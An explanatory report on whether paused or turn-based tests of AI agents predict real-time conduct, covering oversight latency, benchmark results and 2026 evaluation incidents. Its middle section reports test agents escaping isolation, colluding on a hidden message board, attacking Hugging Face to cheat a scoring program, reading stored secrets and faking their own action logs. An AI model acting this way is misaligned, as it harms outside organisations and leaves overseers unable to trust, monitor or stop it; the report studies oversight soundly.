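# Oversight Latency in Simulated Tests of AI Agents: Can Paused or Step-by-Step Tests Predict Conduct in Real Time?

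## What does it mean for a test to wait?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, sending an email or paying for a ticket. The model reasons, names an action and reads the result. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of thought, action and observation that repeats until the task is done.

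Developers usually test such an agent in a simulated environment, where the data is invented and mistakes do no harm, before anyone gives it a real inbox or bank card. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Meta, imitates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cabs, which the agent operates through 101 tools. Some tools only read information, while others write, meaning that they change something. The environment also has a clock, a schedule of events (such as a friend's reply arriving) and a policy for which events trigger a notification to the agent. At the end, a checker compares the changes the agent made with those that human annotators specified.

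A capability test measures whether an agent can do a task. An alignment test can use the same setup to measure whether an agent does something forbidden or harmful when it is able to. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a concert ticket and tells it never to spend more than $100 without asking. A capability test would check whether the agent gets a ticket, while an alignment test would check whether it pays $140 without asking once the cheaper seats are gone. *PropensityBench*, a set of safety tests for agents, distinguishes what models can do from what they would do, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such systematic tendencies in behaviour "propensities". However, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which a system counts as aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, which would make the two tests the same.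 They should be kept separate when studying timing, because an agent that thinks too long and misses the sale has failed at its task without breaking any rule.

Alignment tests often lack a single correct end state to check against, so somebody has to read the transcript of the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one arrangement, in connection with Anthropic's testing tool Petri, in which language models score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people. These people read without time pressure, after the run has ended and it is too late to intervene.

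### The two loops

Waiting is easiest to see in the order in which a test program does things. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows side by side, in a few lines of code, a version that waits and one that doesn't, and presents three games built around the difference. One is Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a grid to eat apples that appear briefly, and loses if the snake hits an obstacle.

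In a turn-based (or synchronous) test, the loop runs like this:

1. The environment shows the agent the grid.
2. The agent thinks for as long as it takes. The environment's code does nothing in the meantime.
3. The agent returns an action, such as "turn up".
4. The environment moves the snake one cell, and the loop starts again.

In a real-time (or live-clock) test, the environment keeps its own schedule:

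1. The environment shows the agent the grid and starts a timer.
2. The agent thinks.
3. When the timer runs out, the environment checks for an action. If one is ready, it applies it. If none is ready, it applies a default action, which in Snake means carrying on in the same direction.
4. The snake moves one cell in either case, and the loop starts again. The agent may still be reasoning about a grid that no longer exists.

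Wen and colleagues time their games with a token clock, which advances with each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model generates. Generation time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so the count stands in for seconds without depending on the hardware. Their settings ranged from 32,000 tokens per step, which is relaxed, down to 4,000. Suppose a snake has one free cell between its head and a wall, and the agent needs 20,000 tokens to work out that it should turn. In the turn-based game, the snake turns and survives. At 8,000 tokens per step, the first default move uses up the free cell, and the second, at 16,000 tokens, puts the snake into the wall 4,000 tokens before the agent would have finished thinking.

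With two free cells the snake barely survives, but the turn takes effect 24,000 tokens after the observation that prompted it, and this gap is the action age. It does more damage when the agent has planned a sequence of moves, since every move assumes a starting point the snake has left. In one case study by Wen and colleagues, the snake moved on while the agent was reasoning, and the agent steered it into a wall by following the obsolete plan.

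At 32,000 tokens per step, the same agent would finish with time to spare, and the game would play out just as the turn-based version does. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one if the interval between updates is long enough. The difference between the two therefore depends on how long the agent thinks relative to how fast its surroundings change. An agent that files monthly reports, for example, already works in nearly turn-based conditions.

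A test waits for the agent if the agent's thinking uses up no simulated time, whether or not the program itself pauses. Gaia2 has a mode called "instant", which removes the time the model spends generating text. This mode waits for the agent, even though a simulated friend can still reply on schedule. To protect results from server outages, Froger and colleagues also stop the simulation while the model responds, then move the clock forward by a matching amount. The program halts in this case, but the test doesn't wait, because the agent's thinking still uses up simulated time.

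Other designs run on ordinary clock time. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, presents ten imitation websites that play back a scripted timeline of events once the agent opens its starting page. A speed setting stretches the timeline. They built the benchmark for tasks in which the agent waits for an event that its own actions cannot bring about, such as concert tickets going on sale.

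### Where the waiting world comes from

The turn-based loop is older than language-model agents. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, rests for the most part on a formalism called the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule giving the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that people ordinarily use this formalism as if the state did not change while the agent chooses. Write $p$ for the world's rule and $\pi$ for the agent's policy, the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Turn-based interaction then moves from one state to the next with probability

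$$\kappa(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\int_A p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_t)\,da .$$

The same $s_t$ appears in both factors. The action lands on the very state the agent was looking at when it chose. In their real-time version, world and agent step together:

$$\kappa(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here, while the agent uses $s_t$ to select $a_{t+1}$, the world keeps changing under $a_t$, the action the agent chose earlier. By the time $a_{t+1}$ takes effect, the state is $s_{t+1}$, which the agent had not seen when it chose. The formula tracks pairs of state and action because the state alone is no longer enough to predict what comes next, which also depends on the action already chosen.

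Ramstedt and Pal describe pausing a simulator during action selection as a trick for forcing real-time problems into a framework that suits board games. But they also prove that real-time interaction with an environment is equivalent to turn-based interaction with an enlarged environment whose state includes the pending action, which amounts to a constant delay of one step. A turn-based test can therefore represent a world that changes while the agent selects an action, but only if the designer builds in the delay, which designers usually don't do.

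Their model gives the agent exactly one time step per action, which is a poor fit for a language model that may reason for many steps, and for longer on some problems than on others. Schneider and colleagues handle this with a null action, so that whenever the agent has no action ready, the environment moves on as if the agent had done nothing. The delay then varies between actions, depending on how long the agent reasons.

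Tool-calling agents inherited the assumption that the environment waits while the agent thinks, along with the training methods. According to Yakushev and colleagues, language models were built for sequences and trained on turn-based interaction. Their training tasks are largely mathematics, coding and computer use. Froger and colleagues observe that in most agent benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. This is often harmless. For example, a code repository that nobody else is editing stays the same while the agent thinks. The assumption becomes doubtful when a test result is used to predict how an agent will behave in a market, on a shared server or in a busy inbox.

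### A pause for the agent and a pause for the reviewer

The people who supervise an agent also need time, and a test can pause for them independently of the agent's thinking. This pause is easy to confuse with one that gives the agent time to think, since both make the simulation stop and start.

A pause for the agent stops the simulated world while the agent reasons. Because thinking then takes no simulated time, the test can overstate how well a slow agent would do in real time. For example, agents did better on Gaia2's time-critical tasks in instant mode.

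A pause for the reviewer holds the agent's action until a person has judged it. This can make oversight look more effective than it would be in real time, because a reviewer who takes ten minutes over each action does as well in the test as one who takes ten seconds, unless the evaluators measure review time. The usual form is step approval, a rule that every action, or every risky one, needs a person's consent before it runs. *Approvers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's test framework Inspect, describes policies under which a human operator approves all of a model's tool calls or only selected ones, as well as automatic approvers that accept, reject or escalate calls.

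A test may include either pause, both or neither. The ticket-buying agent with the $100 limit shows the four cases.

| | A reviewer must approve the purchase | Nobody holds the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **The ticket site freezes while the agent thinks** | Both pauses. Neither slow thinking nor slow reviewing costs anything, so the result can flatter the agent and its oversight together. | Pause for the agent only. A slow agent still gets its seat. People read the transcript afterwards, and the run contains no evidence on whether they could have stopped a $140 payment. |
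| **The ticket site keeps selling while the agent thinks** | Pause for the reviewer only. The agent can lose the seat by thinking too long, but an overpriced purchase cannot slip past a slow reviewer. | Neither pause. The agent can lose the seat, and a person who wants to prevent the payment has to notice and interrupt in time. |

The lower left cell covers two different cases. In the first, the simulation stops its clock during the review, so the review takes no simulated time. In the second, it holds the purchase while the site goes on selling. The reviewer can still veto the purchase, but the offer may have expired by the time consent arrives, and the action age includes the reviewer's minutes as well as the agent's. Real deployments may look more like the second case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that holds an action needing human authority while the agent carries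 on with whatever does not depend on it. Under that arrangement, the world also keeps changing while the action is held.

Approval and interruption also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists them as separate mechanisms: step confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual, and interrupt, pause or takeover to keep the environment from changing faster than a person can make corrections. If the person falls asleep, an agent that needs approval for a purchase never completes it, while an agent supervised only with a stop button does. A test that blocks actions by default therefore gives little information about an agent that proceeds unless someone stops it.

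### Time to react

The lower right cell of the table is where supervision becomes a race, and describing the race takes two quantities. Oversight latency is the time from an agent's harmful or suspect act to the moment a stop takes effect. It has four parts, which may overlap in practice:

$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} .$$

The reaction window, $W$, runs from the first visible sign of a harmful course of action to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. If the act itself is the first sign, the stop comes in time only when $L < W$. If the act stays hidden at first, part of $L$ passes before the window opens, and the rest must be shorter than $W$.

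Discussion of stopping AI systems tends to concentrate on $t_{\text{stop}}$. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls for a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems. A case from outside computing suggests that $t_{\text{stop}}$ may be only a small part of the latency. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. A marked stop button was beside them. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing the button takes only a moment and required no special expertise or permission, so nearly all of the delay lay in noticing, understanding and deciding.

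Those parts are harder with an AI agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what overseers need to act: a correct understanding of the situation, the skill and authority to intervene, the willingness to do so, and coordination where several people share the job. It treats the question of whether any available intervention would still address the risk separately. Each of these can lengthen $L$, and a test that holds every action until someone has judged it measures none of them. Such a test may show that reviewers recognise a bad purchase, but it cannot show that they would have seen it in time.

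Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts behaviour in the setting the test stands for. A perfectly repeatable test can have very little of it. A test can also rank agents correctly without predicting how often each one misbehaves. Suppose agent A breaks the spending limit in 2% of paused runs and agent B in 6%, but on a live site the figures are 10% and 30%. The paused test ranked the agents correctly but underestimated both rates by a factor of five. Someone could rely on it to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether A is safe to deploy.

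Timing is only one reason a test may fail to predict an agent's conduct in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes testing before release less reliable. A world that pauses while the agent thinks might be another clue, though this is conjecture. Researchers have begun to check simulated clocks against real ones. Wen and colleagues repeated part of their work in ordinary clock time and found that their preferred agent design kept its advantage. However, they measured game scores, and a game like Snake doesn't test whether an agent will obey a spending limit.

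The central question is how well tests with one or both pauses predict what an agent will do, and what its supervisors will manage to prevent, when there is neither pause. A related question is what evaluators gain and what they miss when they build environments that give people time to intervene. Few studies directly measure whether agents follow rules in real time. Measurements of skill are easier to find, but they may not predict rule-following, since an agent that plays Snake badly under time pressure may or may not also start to overspend.

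## When do AI agents outpace the people reviewing them?

The evidence mostly suggests that people can keep up with AI agents that work through an ordinary screen, clicking and typing as a person would. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 50 tasks on the same live interfaces, which kept changing while the person or model worked out what to do. Thirty were web tasks, such as winning an auction without bidding above $3,600, and twenty were games, including Snake. The 27 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and five different people attempted each task.

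In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts, against 31.7% for the best agent. But on the web tasks, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%, or 11 of 150 attempts.

Part of the speed gap comes from the setup, because the agents received one screenshot per second while people watched continuous movement. Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, averaged 0.47 seconds per decision on the web tasks but seldom succeeded. Every other model averaged more than a second.

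Tang and colleagues suggest that people did badly on the web tasks because they need longer to understand unfamiliar rules, while agents bring background knowledge and take in detailed instructions quickly. However, participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before pressing Start, and the instructions stayed on the screen afterwards, so reading them was probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that people struggled to apply the rules to a page they had never seen while it was changing. Some may also not have tried very hard, since they were strangers doing paid work and got only one attempt at each task.

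The study did not measure reviewing directly, because participants did the tasks themselves instead of supervising an agent. But a reviewer's job looks more like the web tasks than the games, because it depends much more on understanding a situation than on manual speed. If so, the concern that the 7.3% raises about oversight outweighs the reassurance from the 0.87 seconds.

### How a slower agent gets ahead

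Checking an action usually takes longer than performing it. Tang and colleagues treat 64 tokens per second as a realistic speed for a current model. At the usual estimate of three English words per four tokens, that is about 2,900 words a minute. If a reviewer reads 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult reading English prose, the model writes about twelve times as fast as the reviewer reads. Code or raw tool output would slow the reviewer further.

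An agent can be too slow for its task and still reason too fast for a reviewer to follow. Tang and colleagues describe a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to make a move. It kept rechecking coordinates and missed the limit, producing 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds. A reviewer would need almost five minutes to read that reasoning, more than twenty times as long as the agent took to produce it.

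Reviewing only an agent's actions saves a lot of time, but some actions are hard to judge without the reasoning behind them. A request to open a customer file may be routine or alarming depending on the agent's reason for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer has to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other components, all of which arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They add that the overseer may be unable in practice to find out even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan.

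The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose $N$ agents each act once every $i$ seconds, a fraction $f$ of their actions needs review, and each review takes $r$ seconds. If the agents carry on without waiting for the verdict, a single reviewer keeps up only when

$$N f r \le i .$$

If an agent acts every 6 seconds, which is slow compared with the people in the games, and each review takes 30 seconds, then reviewing every action creates five times as much work as one reviewer can handle. If only one action in twenty needs review, the reviewer can keep up with four agents. A fifth agent leaves two hours of unreviewed work at the end of an eight-hour shift.

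Agents also keep working after the reviewer's shift ends. In this example, the reviewer can barely keep up with four agents during the day, so letting them run overnight leaves sixteen hours of reviewing for the next morning. Hiring more reviewers would help. Flagging fewer actions would too, but only if the filter still catches the ones that need review.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 had all of these features. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in an environment that it intended to keep off the internet. Agents got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

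Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They appear to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat it.

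The messages alone came to roughly nine a minute, day and night, from the evening of July 8 to the end of July 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attack itself contained more than 17,000 events. Spread evenly over the five days from July 9, when agents were already preparing on outside services, that is about one every 25 seconds. A person can click much faster than that, but would need more than 280 hours, or about seven working weeks, to review the log at one minute per event.

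### When did anyone notice?

Reviewers can prevent harm only if the four parts of oversight latency (noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping) together fit inside the reaction window. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long each part takes when the agent isn't set up to wait.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares OpenAI's case with incidents at Anthropic and Google, in which agents under evaluation also reached real organisations. In the Anthropic and Google incidents, an environment that the evaluators believed was closed was mistakenly connected to the internet.

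| What happened | Date of the act (2026) | When someone noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet without permission during training | May 26 | Around the same time | By August 26 |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal software store | From June 26 | First alert June 27, takeover recognised July 5 | By August 26 |
| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face in the week of July 13, OpenAI on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
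| OpenAI: agents break into more of the company's own systems | July 19 | Alert the same day | By August 26 |
| Anthropic: agents access three real organisations | April or later | In a company-wide review before July 30 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | January | After the first review had missed it | September 9 |
| Google: an agent accesses three real organisations | May | By late July | September, through press reports |

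The dates differ in quality. OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own, but Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of what it detected and when, because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The Anthropic and Google dates come from Raftari, who relied on company statements and news reports, except for the April date, which comes from Anadolu Agency (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

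#### Noticing

The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI received the alert that started its response more than eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on July 19. That alert concerned other agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigators found the link to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the attack there had ended, partly because they came across Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected.

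Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner. It described the intrusion as spreading over a weekend and said on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected it "earlier this week", so probably on July 13 or later, roughly two days after the first access. But the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Detection alone took longer than the time available to prevent that part of the harm. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

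Anthropic's fourth case took the longest to come to light. The act happened in January and became public in September, after the company had reviewed its evaluation records and missed it. Raftari reports that this first review left out some sessions. The reviewers were reading old records, so they didn't have to keep pace with a running agent. Their problem was incomplete coverage, which slowing the agent down wouldn't have solved.

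Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect reviewers to notice problems slowly even when they are watching. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, an effect the paper calls approval fatigue, and people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when these are wrong. The paper also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. These effects make long delays plausible, but much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, and the paper, which is a position paper, doesn't estimate how many minutes any of them would add.

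#### Understanding

Once someone has noticed, they still have to work out what is going on. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts in addition to the messages. The three of them spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used around $400,000 worth of AI credits, but had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had also successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

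Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its log, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time at the start because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the material. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

These figures describe investigations after the event, but a supervisor doesn't need a full reconstruction before stopping an agent. Understanding that something is seriously wrong may be enough, though even this can be hard, as OpenAI's experience in June shows.

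#### Deciding

On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

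Noticing had taken about a day, and the responders understood much of what they saw. They had plenty of time but decided against a stop. OpenAI later said that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board by early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

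It is far from certain that a different decision on June 27 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI intervened on July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked the software store offline. It shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and resumed the tests on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and they went on to exploit a different flaw. A stop in June might have delayed the attack by only a few days, unless OpenAI had used that time to find out why the agents kept trying to get out.

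#### Stopping

OpenAI's responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes access keys, and took control of a machine outside the container meant to hold them. The delay includes the time responders took to understand the situation, decide what to do, and begin stopping the runs.

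Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI blocked new launches of the test on July 20 and had shut down the workloads it knew of from that family of models by July 23. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on July 29. A stop button works reasonably well for a single agent on a single machine, but when many copies are running in different places, somebody first has to find them all.

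### Seconds or days?

OpenAI's delay in responding to the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from not noticing it for days. About 205 hours passed between the first access on July 11 and the time responders began stopping runs on July 19, and less than 3% of that delay came after the alert. A reviewer who reacted instantly would have made no practical difference, because there was nothing to react to until the alert.

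I would be wrong to treat this as typical of all agents, however.

Incidents caught within seconds rarely become public, so the known cases are skewed towards those that people were slow to notice. The tests were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company maintains that its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but this is its own judgement about a situation that didn't occur.

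Google said that its agent stopped by itself in all three instances, after it had already gained access. No supervisor had to intervene to stop it, so the case provides little evidence about oversight latency. It does show that an agent's own restraint can come too late to prevent unauthorised access.

Seconds matter most when a single action completes the harm. If the ticket-buying agent from the previous section pays $140 and the sale is final, the reaction window may close before any human reviewer can act. Only a safeguard that applies before the payment goes through, such as a required approval or an automatic block, will help. Raftari reports that Anthropic has since introduced automatic checks that block suspicious actions, end the task and alert a person. Such checks could cut the time it takes to notice a problem from days to seconds, but only for behaviour they can detect.

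A test with step approval shows each action to a reviewer, which cuts the time it takes to notice a problem to almost nothing. In the Hugging Face case, that would have removed more than 97% of OpenAI's delay. The same test could still help evaluators study decisions like the one on June 27, when the responders had the evidence and let the run continue. Evaluators could show reviewers similarly ambiguous evidence, give them unlimited time, and count how often they stop the agent.

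## How much do results change when the world keeps moving?

An agent's score often falls by half or more when the world keeps moving while the agent thinks, and some agents lose nearly all of their score. The agent that scores highest in a paused test can also fall behind a lower-scoring one in real time.

Few researchers have directly compared how agents perform in a paused world and a running one. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed how fourteen other benchmarks handle time. By their count, three include a partial comparison and none includes a full one. Their own benchmark includes a full comparison, as does one by Tang and colleagues that their review omits. The two benchmarks have nearly identical names, RealtimeBench and Realtime-Bench, so it is easier to tell them apart by their authors.

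### How a good move turns bad

Pan and colleagues built 180 tasks from six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (dodging obstacles while running), River (steering a plane and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The model reads a text description of the game and picks from a list of legal actions. While the model is choosing, the game keeps running on the model's previous command.

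They record both the action age, $A$, and the response latency, $R$, which leaves out any wait between the model's answer and the moment the game applies it:

$$R = t_{\text{response}} - t_{\text{observation}}, \qquad A = t_{\text{applied}} - t_{\text{observation}} .$$

The outcome depends on the state of the game when the action takes effect, so a short response latency is no guarantee of a timely action. In one of their Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and a single late answer ended the game:

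1. At tick 201, the model received the board. Turning left was safe.
2. At tick 202, the model had not answered yet, so the snake continued downwards by one cell.
3. The model answered "left" 824 milliseconds after receiving the board, 157 milliseconds too late for tick 202.
4. At tick 203, the game applied the turn. The snake was now one row lower, and turning left took it into a decoy, a piece of fake food that kills it.

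The response latency was 824 milliseconds. The action age was about 1.3 seconds, assuming the model received the board at the start of tick 201. The model's answer was correct for the board it received and would have been a safe move in a paused game.

The margin can be even smaller. In a Temple game, the runner hit a barrier 0.48 seconds after the observation the model had based its jump on.

### How far do scores fall?

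To measure the effect on scores, Pan and colleagues ran two models on 60 of their tasks, ten for each type of game. They changed only the clock and the timing information the model received, keeping the starting conditions, instructions and legal actions the same. GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons before it answers, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, which chooses an action without writing text, took about half a second.

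Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
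| **Average** | **43.9** | **1.5** | **28.3** | **13.5** |

GPT-6.1-sol lost about 97% of its average score when the games kept running, and Jev lost about half. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol went from eating about 36 pieces of food per game to a total of one piece across ten games. It typically took 14 seconds to answer, long enough for the snake to make about 21 moves.

Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. Jev's average fell further, to 10.9 and then 6.6. GPT-6.1-sol's average stayed at about 1.5 because it had little room to fall. Someone who tested it only at normal and double speed might wrongly conclude that speed hardly affects it.

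Jev did about equally badly in both versions of Bird. In that game the model picks a schedule of flaps, and the game carries it out while the model chooses the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this protected Jev from the delay, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

Games like these demand unusually quick reactions, so it helps that most of Tang and colleagues' 50 tasks take place on websites. They compared three clocks, including a wall clock and a paused clock. With the wall clock, the environment advances by the time the model actually takes to respond. With the paused clock, the environment stops while the model is working, then advances one second after each action.

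The third is a token clock, which keeps busy servers from affecting the results. It delays each action by

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model generates between receiving a screenshot and committing to an action, and $\kappa$ is the number of tokens per simulated second. Tang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 64 in their main experiments. An agent that writes 640 tokens before clicking therefore acts 640 / 64 = 10 seconds after receiving the screenshot. It then sees only the most recent screenshot from those ten seconds.

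With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks (35) on the paused clock, 30% (15) on the token clock and 14% (7) on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 70% on the paused clock, but 34% on the token clock and 24% on the wall clock. The wall-clock figures come from the first of three runs, and the other two were within two percentage points for both models.

Both models did better on the token clock than on the wall clock, probably because the token clock counts only the text a model writes, not network delays or the time the model needs to read the screenshot and its own history. For long answers, however, the token clock can count more time than the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Gomoku move took 12.5 seconds in real time but would have taken 23.5 seconds on the token clock.

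### Which agent comes out ahead?

Paused tests can mislead someone choosing between agents, because some agents lose a larger share of their score than others when the world keeps moving. In Pan and colleagues' games, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in every type except River when the games were paused, but Jev won in all six types when they ran live. Someone who used the paused scores to choose a model for live play would have picked the wrong one for five of the six types.

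Tang and colleagues' results contain similar reversals. The table gives the success rates of six models at low reasoning effort. Each wall-clock figure is the average of three runs.

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock | Average time per decision (wall clock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15.3% | 3.7 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27.3% | 2.7 s |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13.3% | 5.0 s |
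| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18.0% | 4.5 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13.3% | 3.3 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15.3% | 1.6 s |

When the simulation paused while each model responded, Claude Opus 5 completed almost four times as many tasks as GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for live conversation. In real time, the two completed about the same number. Kimi K3 went from 18 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the paused test to almost 5 points behind it in real time.

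In real time, the models kept between 22% (Kimi K3) and 96% (GPT-Realtime-2) of their paused scores. Multiplying every paused score by the same fraction would therefore predict real-time scores poorly for most of these models. Time per decision explains some of the variation, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept a larger share of its score than Claude Opus 5 despite being slower.

Results on a token clock also depend on the rate the evaluator chooses. At 64 tokens per second, Kimi K3 completed 24% of the tasks and ranked fourth of the six. At 128 tokens per second, it completed 58% and tied for first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely changed, staying between 54% and 60% at every setting from 32 tokens per second to one where generating tokens took no simulated time.

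#### Sudden drops

Kimi K3's jump is an example of a threshold. An agent that usually finishes thinking just before its surroundings change may do nearly as well as in a paused test, but it can do far worse if the world moves slightly faster.

Wen and colleagues found even steeper drops when they varied the speed of three games: Snake, Freeway (crossing a road full of moving cars) and Overcooked (cooking with a partner who acts independently). They compared planning agents, which can think without a time limit and then carry out a sequence of moves, with reactive agents, which must answer within each step. Scores run from 0 to 1.

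Planning agents averaged a score of 0.92 at 32,000 tokens per step. Their average fell to 0.77 at 16,000 tokens, 0.11 at 8,000 and 0.05 at 4,000. The drop was most abrupt in Overcooked, where they scored 1.00 at 16,000 tokens and 0.09 at 8,000. Reactive agents averaged about 0.39 at every speed, so they began to outscore planning agents somewhere between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens per step.

The reactive agents' scores stayed steady partly because of the test's design. In this experiment, Wen and colleagues limited them to 4,000 tokens per move, so their answers arrived in time even at the fastest setting. When the researchers held the speed at 8,000 tokens per step and made the games harder, the reactive agents' average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15. A paused test would probably reveal this weakness on harder games just as well, because an agent that always answers in time gains nothing from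 a pause.

Wen and colleagues didn't include a fully paused condition, so the most relaxed speed has to serve as the substitute. Their steps were also very slow by human standards, because the service they used took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens. When they gave agents six minutes of real time per step, planning agents scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0.00 in Overcooked, close to the token-clock results. A faster service would shorten those six minutes, but agents wouldn't benefit if the world sped up by the same amount.

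#### Making use of a slow model

A model that scores poorly in live play can still have the skill it showed in paused tests. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol to improve live play without making the game wait for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol analyzed Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. For Snake, one instruction was to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. With these instructions, Jev's average live score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and its scores improved in all six types of game.

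The paused practice seems to have helped. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions after one round of studying failures but neither model practised, Jev scored 13.1, slightly worse than with no new instructions. When both models practised, Jev scored 19.4 after one round. The full method also used more practice games than the reduced versions, which may account for some of the difference.

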